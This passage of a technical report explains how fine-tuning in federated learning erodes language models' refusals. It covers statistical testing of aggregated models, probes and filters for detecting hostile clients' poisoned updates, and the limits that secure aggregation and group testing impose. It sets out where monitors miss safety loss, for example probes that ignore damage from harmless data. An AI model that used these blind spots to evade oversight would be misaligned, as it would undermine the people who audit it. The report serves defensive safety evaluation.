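The methods are likely to fail when a client's task requires changing how the model responds to dangerous-sounding requests. For example, a poisons helpline wants the model to state a dangerous dose where it used to refuse. GuardSpace would limit any change on prompts that resemble its harmful ones, and SaLoRA would remove the part of the update that alters the model's usual response to them. If the helpline's useful update were (3, 4) and changes in the second direction were blocked, only (3, 0) would remain. AsFT's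 penalty would allow some of the change the client needs, but it would also allow some unsafe changes.

A constraint that covers the whole federation lowers task accuracy for the few clients that need the protected directions. If training would have raised the helpline's accuracy by 20 points and the constraint prevents that gain, the average over ten equally weighted clients is only two points lower than it would have been. The operator should therefore check each client's task score before deciding that a constraint has little effect on accuracy.

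## How should the combined model be tested?

The server should give the starting model and the aggregated model the same fixed set of harmful prompts and compare their answers prompt by prompt. This requires no client data and works even under secure aggregation. The test measures the model's behavior regardless of what caused it to change, but the result depends on the scoring method, the languages and the number of prompts. If the server compares each round only with the previous one, it can miss a large loss of safety that builds up slowly.

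### Why two metrics differ by 36 points

Ye and colleagues scored their all-benign WildChat model 79.04 by refusal phrases and 43.27 by MD-Judge. These scores fit a test of 520 prompts in which 411 answers contained a refusal phrase and MD-Judge rated 225 answers safe. At least 411 − 225 = 186 answers must then have contained a refusal phrase even though MD-Judge rated them unsafe.

Either metric could be wrong about those answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists soft refusals, compliance after a safety warning and partial help as behaviours that phrase matching handles badly.

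Judge models tend to make a different mistake, which is to mark safe answers as unsafe. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, people checked 500 of a judge's ratings and found that it had marked 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe, but only 3 of 186 unsafe answers as safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as why the request was dangerous. Some of the 186 disputed WildChat answers may be of this kind. If MD-Judge had the same error rates, its 43% would correspond to a true figure of about 49%, still far below 79%.

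MD-Judge is probably a better guide than keyword matching, which it clearly outperformed on labelled answers in *SALAD-Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced it. But judges disagree with one another. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven on the same answers and found an agreement of about 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Judges that assess whether the model complied differed systematically from classifiers that detect categories of harmful content.

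A server can avoid part of this problem by using one judge throughout. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. They may not cancel if training changes the style of the answers. For example, a judge like the one in *SARSteer* could rate a model as less safe just because it started explaining its refusals at length.

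### Short answers and equal capability

Some fine-tuned models score badly on safety tests because they no longer write proper answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, from June 2026, describes models trained on multiple-choice science questions that then answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe, and the harmfulness rate it measured for Qwen3-8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%.

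This could easily happen to hospitals that train a model to label drugs and diagnoses. If the model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a list of labels, a phrase match would also count the answer as compliance, so the two metrics would agree but both be wrong. The paper recommends measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. Reading a few dozen answers would also reveal the problem.

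The paper mainly argues that researchers should tune each method for the task before comparing their safety. Otherwise a model can look safer because it has learned less. The paper illustrates this by comparing ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA. The table gives task accuracy, then the share of 1,840 harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer. The two SafeLoRA columns show the most accurate and the safest of the versions the team trained.

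| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

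On maths, SafeLoRA halved the Llama model's unsafe answers with almost no loss of accuracy, but the safest version had learned very little maths. On science, the most accurate SafeLoRA versions were less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA.

A server can compare two training settings by measuring safety at the same level of task performance. Suppose that after 50 rounds one model solves 68% of the clients' problems and answers 7% of harmful prompts, while a model trained with a more cautious setting solves 60% and answers 4%. The fair comparison is between the cautious model and the first model at the earlier round when it also solved 60%. This requires a task whose answers a program can check, which a federation training a model to answer patients' questions may not have.

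The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

### The same model can refuse once and comply the next time

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues gave the same models 440 harmful prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores varied between runs, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one run and wrote a xenophobic attack in another.

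The team also repeated the training with different random seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, a small Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the prompts, depending on the seed. A server operator who only needs to know whether their own model is safe can ignore the variation between seeds, but still has to account for the variation between answers.

Lowering the temperature to zero is a poor solution because it could make a model look safer than it is for users. Fine-tuned Llama models were, on average, more harmful at 0.7 than at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends instead collecting several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores. The server could also count how many prompts get at least one harmful answer, because users can ask again. A model that complies with a request 10% of the time has a 41% chance of complying at least once in five attempts.

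Some newer models reason before they answer, which can hide a change in their safety behavior. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it deliberately harmful, and tested whether the model would seek resources or access it didn't need. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points lower with reasoning on and 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. If clients can switch reasoning off, the server should test the model both ways.

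### An English test can miss a loss in Portuguese

Clients in a federation are often in different countries, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests in one language while still refusing them in another. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small instruct models on each version, then tested them in English and in the training language.

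The largest change was in Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese after one epoch of training in that language, although its results on English tests hardly changed or improved. The models usually started with lower compliance rates in other languages than in English, which makes a fourfold rise easier to reach. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, training on Portuguese data with a gentler setting raised compliance from 30.2% to 36.8% in English and from 17.7% to 42.5% in Portuguese.

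Some models became less safe after training, but the smallest Qwen model refused more in most languages, possibly because its general quality was declining. Changes in safety did not consistently follow changes in scores on a general knowledge test, so a stable score is not evidence that refusals are intact.

The server therefore needs harmful prompts in every language that clients train in or users write in. Native speakers should check the translations, as they did in this study. The judge may also be weaker in some languages. The team translated the answers back into English for scoring, and people rated at least 91% of these translations accurate for six languages, but only 74% for Irish and Tagalog.

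### How small a loss can the server detect?

A test with few prompts can miss a serious loss. When Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 examples of correct medical advice, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.1% to 78.6%. A hospital federation would worry about a drop of 8.5 points, but the test had only 35 prompts and could reliably detect only drops of 11 to 23 points.

The standard error of a refusal rate p on n prompts is

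SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the model refuses 95% of 520 prompts, the standard error of its refusal rate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 520), or 0.96 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 1.9 points either way.

Suppose the model's refusal rate falls by 0.3 percentage points per round, which is one or two prompts out of 520. No comparison with the previous round could distinguish that from chance. But if the decline continues for 100 rounds, the refusal rate falls from 95% to 65%. Comparing every round with the starting model reveals the decline, because the gap grows while the measurement error stays roughly the same.

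Using the same prompts each time narrows the error further. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts where the two models' results differ. If the models are equally safe, a change in either direction is equally likely, and the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(f / n)

where f is the share of prompts whose result changed. Suppose the starting model refuses 494 of 520 prompts and the aggregated model refuses 484. If 15 refusals turned into answers and 5 answers into refusals, the question is how often 20 coin tosses would give at least 15 heads. The probability is 2.1%, which is fairly good evidence of a real loss. Treating the two scores as independent would give about 9%.

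The table shows the smallest drop in the refusal rate that a server would detect 80% of the time, about 2.8 standard errors. It assumes that the rate is near 95% and that results differ on 4% of prompts. The last column shows how many rounds a steady loss of 0.3 points per round would take to reach the paired limit.

| Prompts | Detectable drop, independent scores | Detectable drop, same prompts | Rounds to reach it |
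|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 points | 5.6 points | 19 |
| 520 | 3.8 points | 2.5 points | 9 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 5 |

Detecting a 0.3-point difference between consecutive rounds would take about 35,000 prompts under the same assumptions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models, paired testing typically needed less than half the number of prompts given by the standard formula for independent scores.

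Translated prompts add less information than the same number of new prompts, because a model that refuses a request in English will often refuse it in Danish too. Miller examined a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The test's standard error was 1.88 times what 2,500 independent questions would give, so it was only as informative as about 700 independent questions. A server should report each language separately rather than pool all the answers as if they were independent.

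Reusing prompts has a drawback too, because repeated tests on the same questions hide the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). The model might keep refusing these 520 prompts but start answering other harmful ones. The server should therefore keep a second set for the final test and use neither set for realignment.

Frequent testing also causes false alarms. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the questions. Running each of the ten tests at the 0.5% level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%. With 520 prompts, this stricter level raises the smallest detectable drop only from 2.5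 to 3.0 points.

### A testing schedule

These limits suggest a schedule for a federation of 100 rounds. Its thresholds are judgement calls, since no published study has tested such a schedule in a federation.

| Check | Prompts or data | When | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 520 fixed prompts, with a judge model and a phrase match | before training, then every 10 rounds | judge score 3 points below the starting model, with a paired probability below 0.5% |
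| Clients' languages | checked translations of the same prompts | same | same limit in any one language |
| Over-refusal | the 250 safe prompts in XSTest | same | refusals up by 5 points |
| Clients' task | each client's own test score | same | any client's score falls below its starting level |
| Coherence | perplexity, and 50 answers that a person reads | same | many meaningless answers |
| Wider safety | unused prompts, jailbreaks and requests from the clients' field | before release | clearly worse than the starting model |

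Testing every ten rounds is reasonable because a loss of 0.3 points per round would add up to 3 points by the first test. If clients use each new model immediately, the federation should test every round before sending the model out, and use a stricter probability threshold to allow for the extra tests. The server should also retest the starting model each time, because in Kaplan's experiments an unchanged model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

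When a safety check crosses its threshold, the server should collect new answers to see whether the drop in safety persists. If it does, the server should pause the federation, realign the model and repeat every check, including those for over-refusal and performance on the clients' task. If realignment fails, the server can return to the last version that passed, so it needs to keep earlier copies.

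The operator also needs an absolute minimum for safety, because a model that starts with a refusal rate of 70% could pass every comparison and still be too unsafe to release. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to test whether a model meets such a minimum with an imperfect judge, using a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's errors. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, a model whose answers were 90% safe would score only about 78%, so an operator who requires 90% should set the pass mark for the judge's score at about 78%.

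### What the test would still miss

General prompts reveal little about harms specific to a client's field. MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful medical requests, fills part of this gap for hospitals. Clients in other fields may have to write their own prompts.

A refusal test also misses bad advice in reply to legitimate questions. In Kaplan's experiment, the model trained entirely on harmful medical advice gave harmful answers to 54% of new medical questions with reasoning off. Such answers are hard to score automatically. Kaplan's classifier caught only 77% of answers known to be harmful. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judge models were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better on overt harms such as violence. A hospital federation should therefore have clinicians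 read a sample of the answers.

A passing score also doesn't cover models that clients personalise afterwards. The multilingual experiments show that one pass through 1,000 harmless examples can weaken refusals. The server cannot test a model that never leaves a client's device, but it can send clients the prompts, the judge and the starting model's results so they can repeat the comparison themselves.

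## Can the server tell which client's update weakened safety?

If one client trained on a lot of harmful text, a server that sees every update can probably identify it. If harmless data weakened the model's safety, current detectors are not designed to find which client was responsible, and there may be no single client responsible. Secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, but the server can still test the combined model, compare groups of clients, or ask clients to run tests themselves.

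### Testing each client's model

Without secure aggregation, the server receives each client's adapter separately. It can attach each one to the original weights and test the resulting model on the same 520 harmful prompts it gave the model it sent out. With three clients per round, this adds three tests.

This should expose a client whose data are mostly harmful. In centralised experiments by Qi and colleagues (2024), six training steps on harmful examples removed most refusals. Clients in the chat-log federations take ten steps per round, though a lower learning rate would slow the damage.

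A slow loss is much harder to trace. One test of a client's model can detect a drop of about 2.5 points, the same limit as for the aggregated model. Averaging the results over 30 rounds lowers that limit to 2.5 / √30, or about 0.45 points per round. A client whose training lowers the score by 0.3 points per round would still go undetected, and after 30 rounds the training would be nearly over.

### Do harmful updates look different?

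Comparing the clients' updates would take less computation than testing every model, but the evidence on whether it works is conflicting. Ye and colleagues trained ten clients in a federation, two on each of five datasets, of which three were ordinary and two harmful. At round 100, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and saw no clusters. Krum, a filter that keeps only updates close to the others, gave zero weight to two benign clients.

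In Ye and colleagues' main ten-client runs, three hostile clients lowered the MD-Judge safety score by 31 to 55 points, and none of six update filters recovered more than 5.4 points. Ye and colleagues explain that harmful and ordinary data both train the model to answer directly and in detail, so the updates look alike.

Tao and colleagues, however, separated harmful updates from ordinary ones almost perfectly with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Both findings can be true because the probe learns from labelled examples which direction separates the two kinds of update, while a similarity score combines all directions.

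In the earlier drift example, two updates looked almost unrelated because each had a shared component of 0.02 and a random part of length 0.1. But if the random part is spread evenly over 40,000 weights, its typical size in any one direction is 0.1 / √40,000 = 0.0005. In the direction of the shared component, the shared component is therefore 40 times as large as the random part.

Detection may also depend on the training round. Ye and colleagues compared updates in the last round, when the learning rate was lowest. Tao and colleagues found that two of their three detectors became less precise in later rounds.

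Filters that need no labels also do better on some models than on others. In Tao and colleagues' runs with 30% hostile clients, seven filters raised Llama3.1-8B's MD-Judge score by less than six points. A filter called FLAME raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.35 to 69.23 in one run.

### How the probe works

Before the real training begins, the server simulates a federation in which half the clients are hostile and saves labelled updates from the first ten rounds. For each update, it takes the change in the B matrices of the model's first layer since the client started training. For Llama3.1-8B this is a list x of about 41,000 numbers, judging by the size of the adapter. The probe then computes

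s = σ(a · x / ‖x‖ + c)

where the simulation supplies the values of a and c, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Dividing by the length ‖x‖ means that only the update's direction counts. The server treats an update as harmful if s is at least 0.8.

Tao and colleagues tried three versions. The step-level version scores the client's weights after every local step and keeps a running tally. The client-level version scores only the final update of each round. In the shadow version, each client also trains a second adapter that never enters the average. Because this adapter stays separate from the changing shared model, its updates remain comparable with those used to train the probe. This roughly doubles the client's memory use, from 21 GB to 41 GB for Llama.

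The score then sets each client's share of the average:

share of client k = n_k w_k / Σ n_j w_j

In the shadow version, w = (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the fraction of local steps that the probe flags. Suppose three equally large clients have 0, 1 and 10 of their ten steps flagged. Their values of w are 1, 0.48 and 0, so their shares are 68%, 32% and 0%. One false alarm in ten steps therefore roughly halves a client's influence relative to a client with none. If the average w falls below 0.2, the server skips the round.

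The table shows results with LMSYS-Chat as the ordinary data and 30% hostile clients. The detection rates are for Llama.

| Method | Harmful updates caught | Benign updates flagged | MD-Judge, Llama | MD-Judge, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 14.81 | 44.23 |
| Step-level | 98.0% | 4.75% | 76.35 | 58.46 |
| Client-level | 100% | 7.5% | 65.96 | 56.73 |
| Shadow | 100% | 0% | 77.12 | 96.92 |
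| No hostile clients, no detector | – | – | 75.77 | 96.15 |

The shadow version fully undid the hostile clients' damage to both models. The other two did much worse on Qwen, where even DnC, one of the ordinary filters, scored higher (67.12).

These conditions favour the probe because the hostile clients' data came from the same harmful dataset as the probe's training examples, although the examples were different. Every client must also start from the same random adapter values as in the simulation, and a new base model needs a new probe.

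### When clients move on to new tasks

Harmful updates may look different once clients train on something new, so Ma and colleagues retrain their detector on labelled updates at the start of each task. To preserve what the detector learned before, they find the main directions of its earlier inputs and remove the part of each change to the detector that would affect its response to them. GuardSpace applies the same idea to the language model.

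After four tasks, this detector classified 94.5% of updates correctly on average, compared with 87.0% to 92.5% for the three versions from Tao and colleagues. On a fifth topic that it had not trained on, it classified 96.6% correctly, compared with 77.2% to 91.7% for those versions. Its average accuracy on old tasks still fell by 6.5 points.

The benefit to the shared model varied. After the third task, its rule-based score was 85.47, compared with 80.50 under the shadow version, but after the fourth the two scores were nearly equal (92.54 and 92.13). A federation of well-meaning hospitals that regularly adds new kinds of notes would need to prepare labelled examples of harmful updates for each kind, which is a lot of work.

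### Why probes overlook harmless data

The bigger problem for a benign federation is how updates are labeled. Both teams label an update by the data that produced it, so an update from harmless data counts as benign even if it weakens refusals. The probe therefore learns to ignore the kind of damage that well-meaning clients cause.

With WildChat as the ordinary data, the shadow version brought Llama's MD-Judge score back to 51.35, about the same as without hostile clients. The probe did not undo any effect WildChat itself had on the model's safety.

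Ma and colleagues add a check that looks more promising, because it measures how far each part of a client's adapter departs from past behaviour. But the server keeps a fraction

g = exp(−λ(1 − s)D)

of each part, where D is the size of the departure, λ sets the strictness, and s is the client's safety score from the detector. If the detector considers the client safe, s is 1 and g is 1, however unusual the update.

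Clients unaware that their data contains harmful text fall somewhere between these cases. If 1% of a client's text were harmful, it would train on one or two harmful examples out of 160 in a round, so its update would mostly reflect ordinary data. In the experiments, only hostile clients had harmful text, so the results do not show whether a probe would detect an unaware client.

A server could instead label simulated updates by their effect. It would train copies of the model on many harmless datasets, measure how many refusals each copy lost, and train the probe to predict that number. Wang and colleagues' results from centralised training suggest this could work, since movement in their danger direction separated the riskiest harmless examples from the safest.

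Even a perfect probe would not help if every client weakens safety a little. Suppose ten equally large clients each add 0.02 of unsafe drift. The average is 0.02, and it stays there if the server drops any one of them, or any five. If one client had instead added 0.2 and the others nothing, the average would also be 0.02 and the aggregated model could be just as unsafe, but the server could remove the drift entirely by dropping that client.

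### What secure aggregation hides

Many federations will not let the server see individual updates at all, because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. The standard solution comes from Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. As *DisAgg* (2026) explains, each pair of clients agrees on a secret key and expands it into a mask, a long list of random numbers with one entry per weight. Client i then sends

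y_i = x_i + Σ_{j<i} m_ij − Σ_{j>i} m_ij

where x_i is its update and m_ij is the mask it shares with client j. One client in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the sum.

The three hospitals from the first example show how this works for a single weight. Their updates were +0.10, 0 and −0.10, and their shares of the data were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each hospital multiplies its update by its share, which gives 0.01, 0 and −0.06, or 1, 0 and −6 in hundredths. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock with 100 hours, and the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. Each pair of hospitals shares a mask, which is 37 for hospitals 1 and 2, 58 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 81 for hospitals 2 and 3.

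| Hospital | Weighted update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −37 − 58 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | +37 − 81 | 56 |
| 3 | −6 | +58 + 81 | 33 |
| Sum | −5 | 0 | 95, which stands for −5 |

The server recovers −0.05, the same average as before. The 6 that hospital 1 sent reveals nothing about its update, because any update could have produced that number with different masks.

If hospital 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the masks it shared with the other hospitals no longer cancel, so those hospitals help the server reconstruct them. But if hospital 3 was only slow, the server could use the reconstructed masks to read its late update. To prevent this, each hospital also adds a private mask, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes.

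Some versions of secure aggregation also guard against a dishonest server. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), clients check cryptographic proofs that they received the right keys from the server. These proofs don't show whether a client's update is safe.

The server cannot test clients one by one under this protocol, because a masked adapter is only random numbers. The probe fails too, because it must divide each update by that update's length, but the server must choose each client's weight before adding the updates together.

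The server can still test the combined update without further loss of privacy, because it already holds the aggregated model. *SAFELearning* (2021) argues that hostile updates are hard to detect by testing the model because the server may have no suitable test data. This is a serious problem when testing a hospital's private task but a minor one when testing refusals, since sets of harmful prompts are public.

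### Comparing groups of clients

When different clients take part in each round, the server can get some clue about who is responsible by comparing the average change in refusals in rounds that include a given client with the average in rounds that don't. In the chat-log set-up, each client takes part in about 30 of 100 rounds and supplies a third of the averaged update in each. With 520 prompts, a client would have to lower the refusal rate by at least 1.6 points more per round than the others to stand out. This method uses only sums the server would see anyway, though it reveals something about the quality of each client's data.

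Smaller groups give a sharper signal. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrowed group testing from medicine, where laboratories pool blood samples to run fewer tests. It put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four and used secure aggregation within each group. The server tests the eight group models and works out which clients best explain the results. For example, if group {1, 2, 4} fails and group {2, 3, 5} passes, clients 1 and 4 are more likely to be responsible than client 2, which also belongs to the group that passed.

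The experiments used image classifiers. In one, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer, and the final model made the same mistake with 38.4% of horses. One round of group testing cut that to 5.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.5%.

A run on skin images without hostile clients is more relevant here. Group testing reduced the share of melanomas that the model mistook for moles from 25.9% to 15.9%, apparently by excluding honest clients with unusual data, while overall accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. Unlike a probe, group testing measures what an update does, so it can catch unintended harm. But it might also exclude a federation's poisons helpline because the helpline's data is unusual.

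Group testing weakens privacy because each client's update is summed with fewer others. If the groups are badly chosen, a client could lose its privacy entirely, since subtracting the sum for {A, B} from the sum for {A, B, C} reveals C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose groups for which no combination of sums isolates fewer than four clients. The round with the group tests also needs about twice as much communication as a normal one.

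*SMTFL* (2025) puts clients in groups of three and gives every member of a group the same score, so a client whose update did no harm can be blamed for another member's. It regroups the clients in later rounds to narrow down which ones are responsible.

Averaging four clients' updates also dilutes the effect the server is looking for. If one client's training causes a 4-point loss and the others' causes none, the group model loses about 1 point, assuming losses average the way the weights do. Detecting a 1-point loss would take about 3,100 prompts per group, or about 25,000 for all eight groups.

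Group testing isn't useful if every client weakens refusals equally. A test with a fixed pass mark would fail every group, and the method would flag all 15 clients. The test that Xhemrishi and colleagues used treats the best-scoring cluster of groups as clean, so it would flag no clients if all the groups scored alike.

### Tests that clients run themselves

A client knows its own update, so it can do something that the server cannot. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, point out that after each round a client can subtract its update from the new model and compare the two:

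effect of client i = v(M) − v(M − U_i)

M is the new model, U_i is the client's share of the change, and v is any test score, such as the refusal rate. If the new model refuses 92% of harmful prompts and the version without one hospital's update refuses 94.5%, that hospital's effect is −2.5 points.

The hospital would then have to report a result that could get it excluded. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues therefore propose a score that the server calculates only from the other clients' reports. In tests with nine clients, the score's ranking correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with the ranking from a method that tries every combination of clients and needs far more computation. The ranking from the simple subtraction correlated at 0.55 to 0.82. All these tests used image classifiers.

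However, the cross-client score spreads blame across clients. In an example from the paper, three clients contribute 0, 1 and 2 units but receive scores of 0.75, 1 and 1.25. If these units were losses of safety, the client that caused none would take a quarter of the blame. Clients can also lower one another's scores with false reports. In a test with six clients, each client supplied between 13% and 31% of every other client's score.

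The method reveals little private information, because the server receives only a few numbers per client. But each client has to run the harmful prompts through several versions of the model, which is feasible for ten hospitals but probably not for phones. If ten hospitals contributed equally to the loss of safety, each would find that removing its own update restores about a tenth of what was lost. The federation would then at least know that no one client is to blame.

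### Proofs, split trust and protected hardware

Cryptography also lets a client prove something about an update without revealing the update. In *VFEFL* (2025), clients encrypt their models and attach proofs that the server checks before combining the models. The method needs at least two honest clients to be secure.

A proof is practical only for a condition that takes little computation to check, such as a limit on an update's length. Proving that a client's model still refuses harmful requests would be far harder. With 520 prompts, 200 tokens per answer and eight billion weights, the proof would have to cover about 1.7 quadrillion arithmetic operations. A proof about the probe's score would need only about 41,000 multiplications and a little extra arithmetic, but like the probe, it would miss safety damage caused by harmless data. A proof that shows only pass or fail reveals little private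 information.

Other designs let the server learn slightly more. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes PEAR, a system that measures how similar encrypted updates are and weights them accordingly. However, Ye and colleagues found that similarity is a weak signal here. Xhemrishi and colleagues mention an earlier protocol that shows the server the distance between every pair of updates, and warn that it is unclear what else those distances reveal.

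Another option is to split the work between two servers. *SecureFed* (2025) describes one such system, ELSA, which can detect hostile behaviour without either server seeing a client's update. This privacy depends on the servers never cooperating, so ten hospitals would need two operators that they trust not to share data with each other.

Trusted hardware could run the full test on every client's update inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operator cannot read. The enclave can prove which program it is running. Clients would send it encrypted updates, and it would test each one and release only the sum and the test results. Clients would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the test program, and a flaw in the chip or the program could expose every update. The enclave would also face the same statistical limits as a server that sees every update.

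### Do privacy rules hide the loss?

Oh and Bui argue that these difficulties come from the design of federated learning. They use the term "silent failures" for cases where a model's behaviour gets worse without triggering an alert. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, where problems would first appear. Averages can also hide a serious decline that affects only a few clients, and small declines may build up over the rounds before anyone notices.

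They support this with a survey of twelve benchmarks, six for federated learning and six for centralised testing. They rated whether each measures a gradual loss of safety. Four of the centralised benchmarks, including JailbreakBench and HarmBench, do so directly. None of the federated benchmarks does so directly, and only FedLLM-Bench does so in part.

The survey is weaker evidence than these counts suggest. Oh and Bui acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement. Of the six federated benchmarks, they list only FedLLM-Bench as being about tuning language models. The others mostly measure how well training copes with varied data or devices, so there was little reason to include refusals.

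A simple reply to the main argument is that the server can test the aggregated model. Oh and Bui write that centralised benchmarks need access that federated privacy rules out, but a refusal test needs only the model and a list of prompts. The gap in the benchmarks therefore seems to be mostly due to habit, at least for general refusals.

In some encrypted systems, however, only the clients can decrypt the aggregated model, so one of them would have to run the test. Averages can also mislead, as Oh and Bui describe. If 5% of the prompts are in one language and refusals in that language fall by 20 points, the overall score falls by only 1 point, too little for a 520-prompt test to detect. Separate scores for each language would solve this, but only for groups that the server knows about.

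The argument is strongest for models that clients personalise after the last round, because only the client can test such a model, and the client can decide not to report a bad result.
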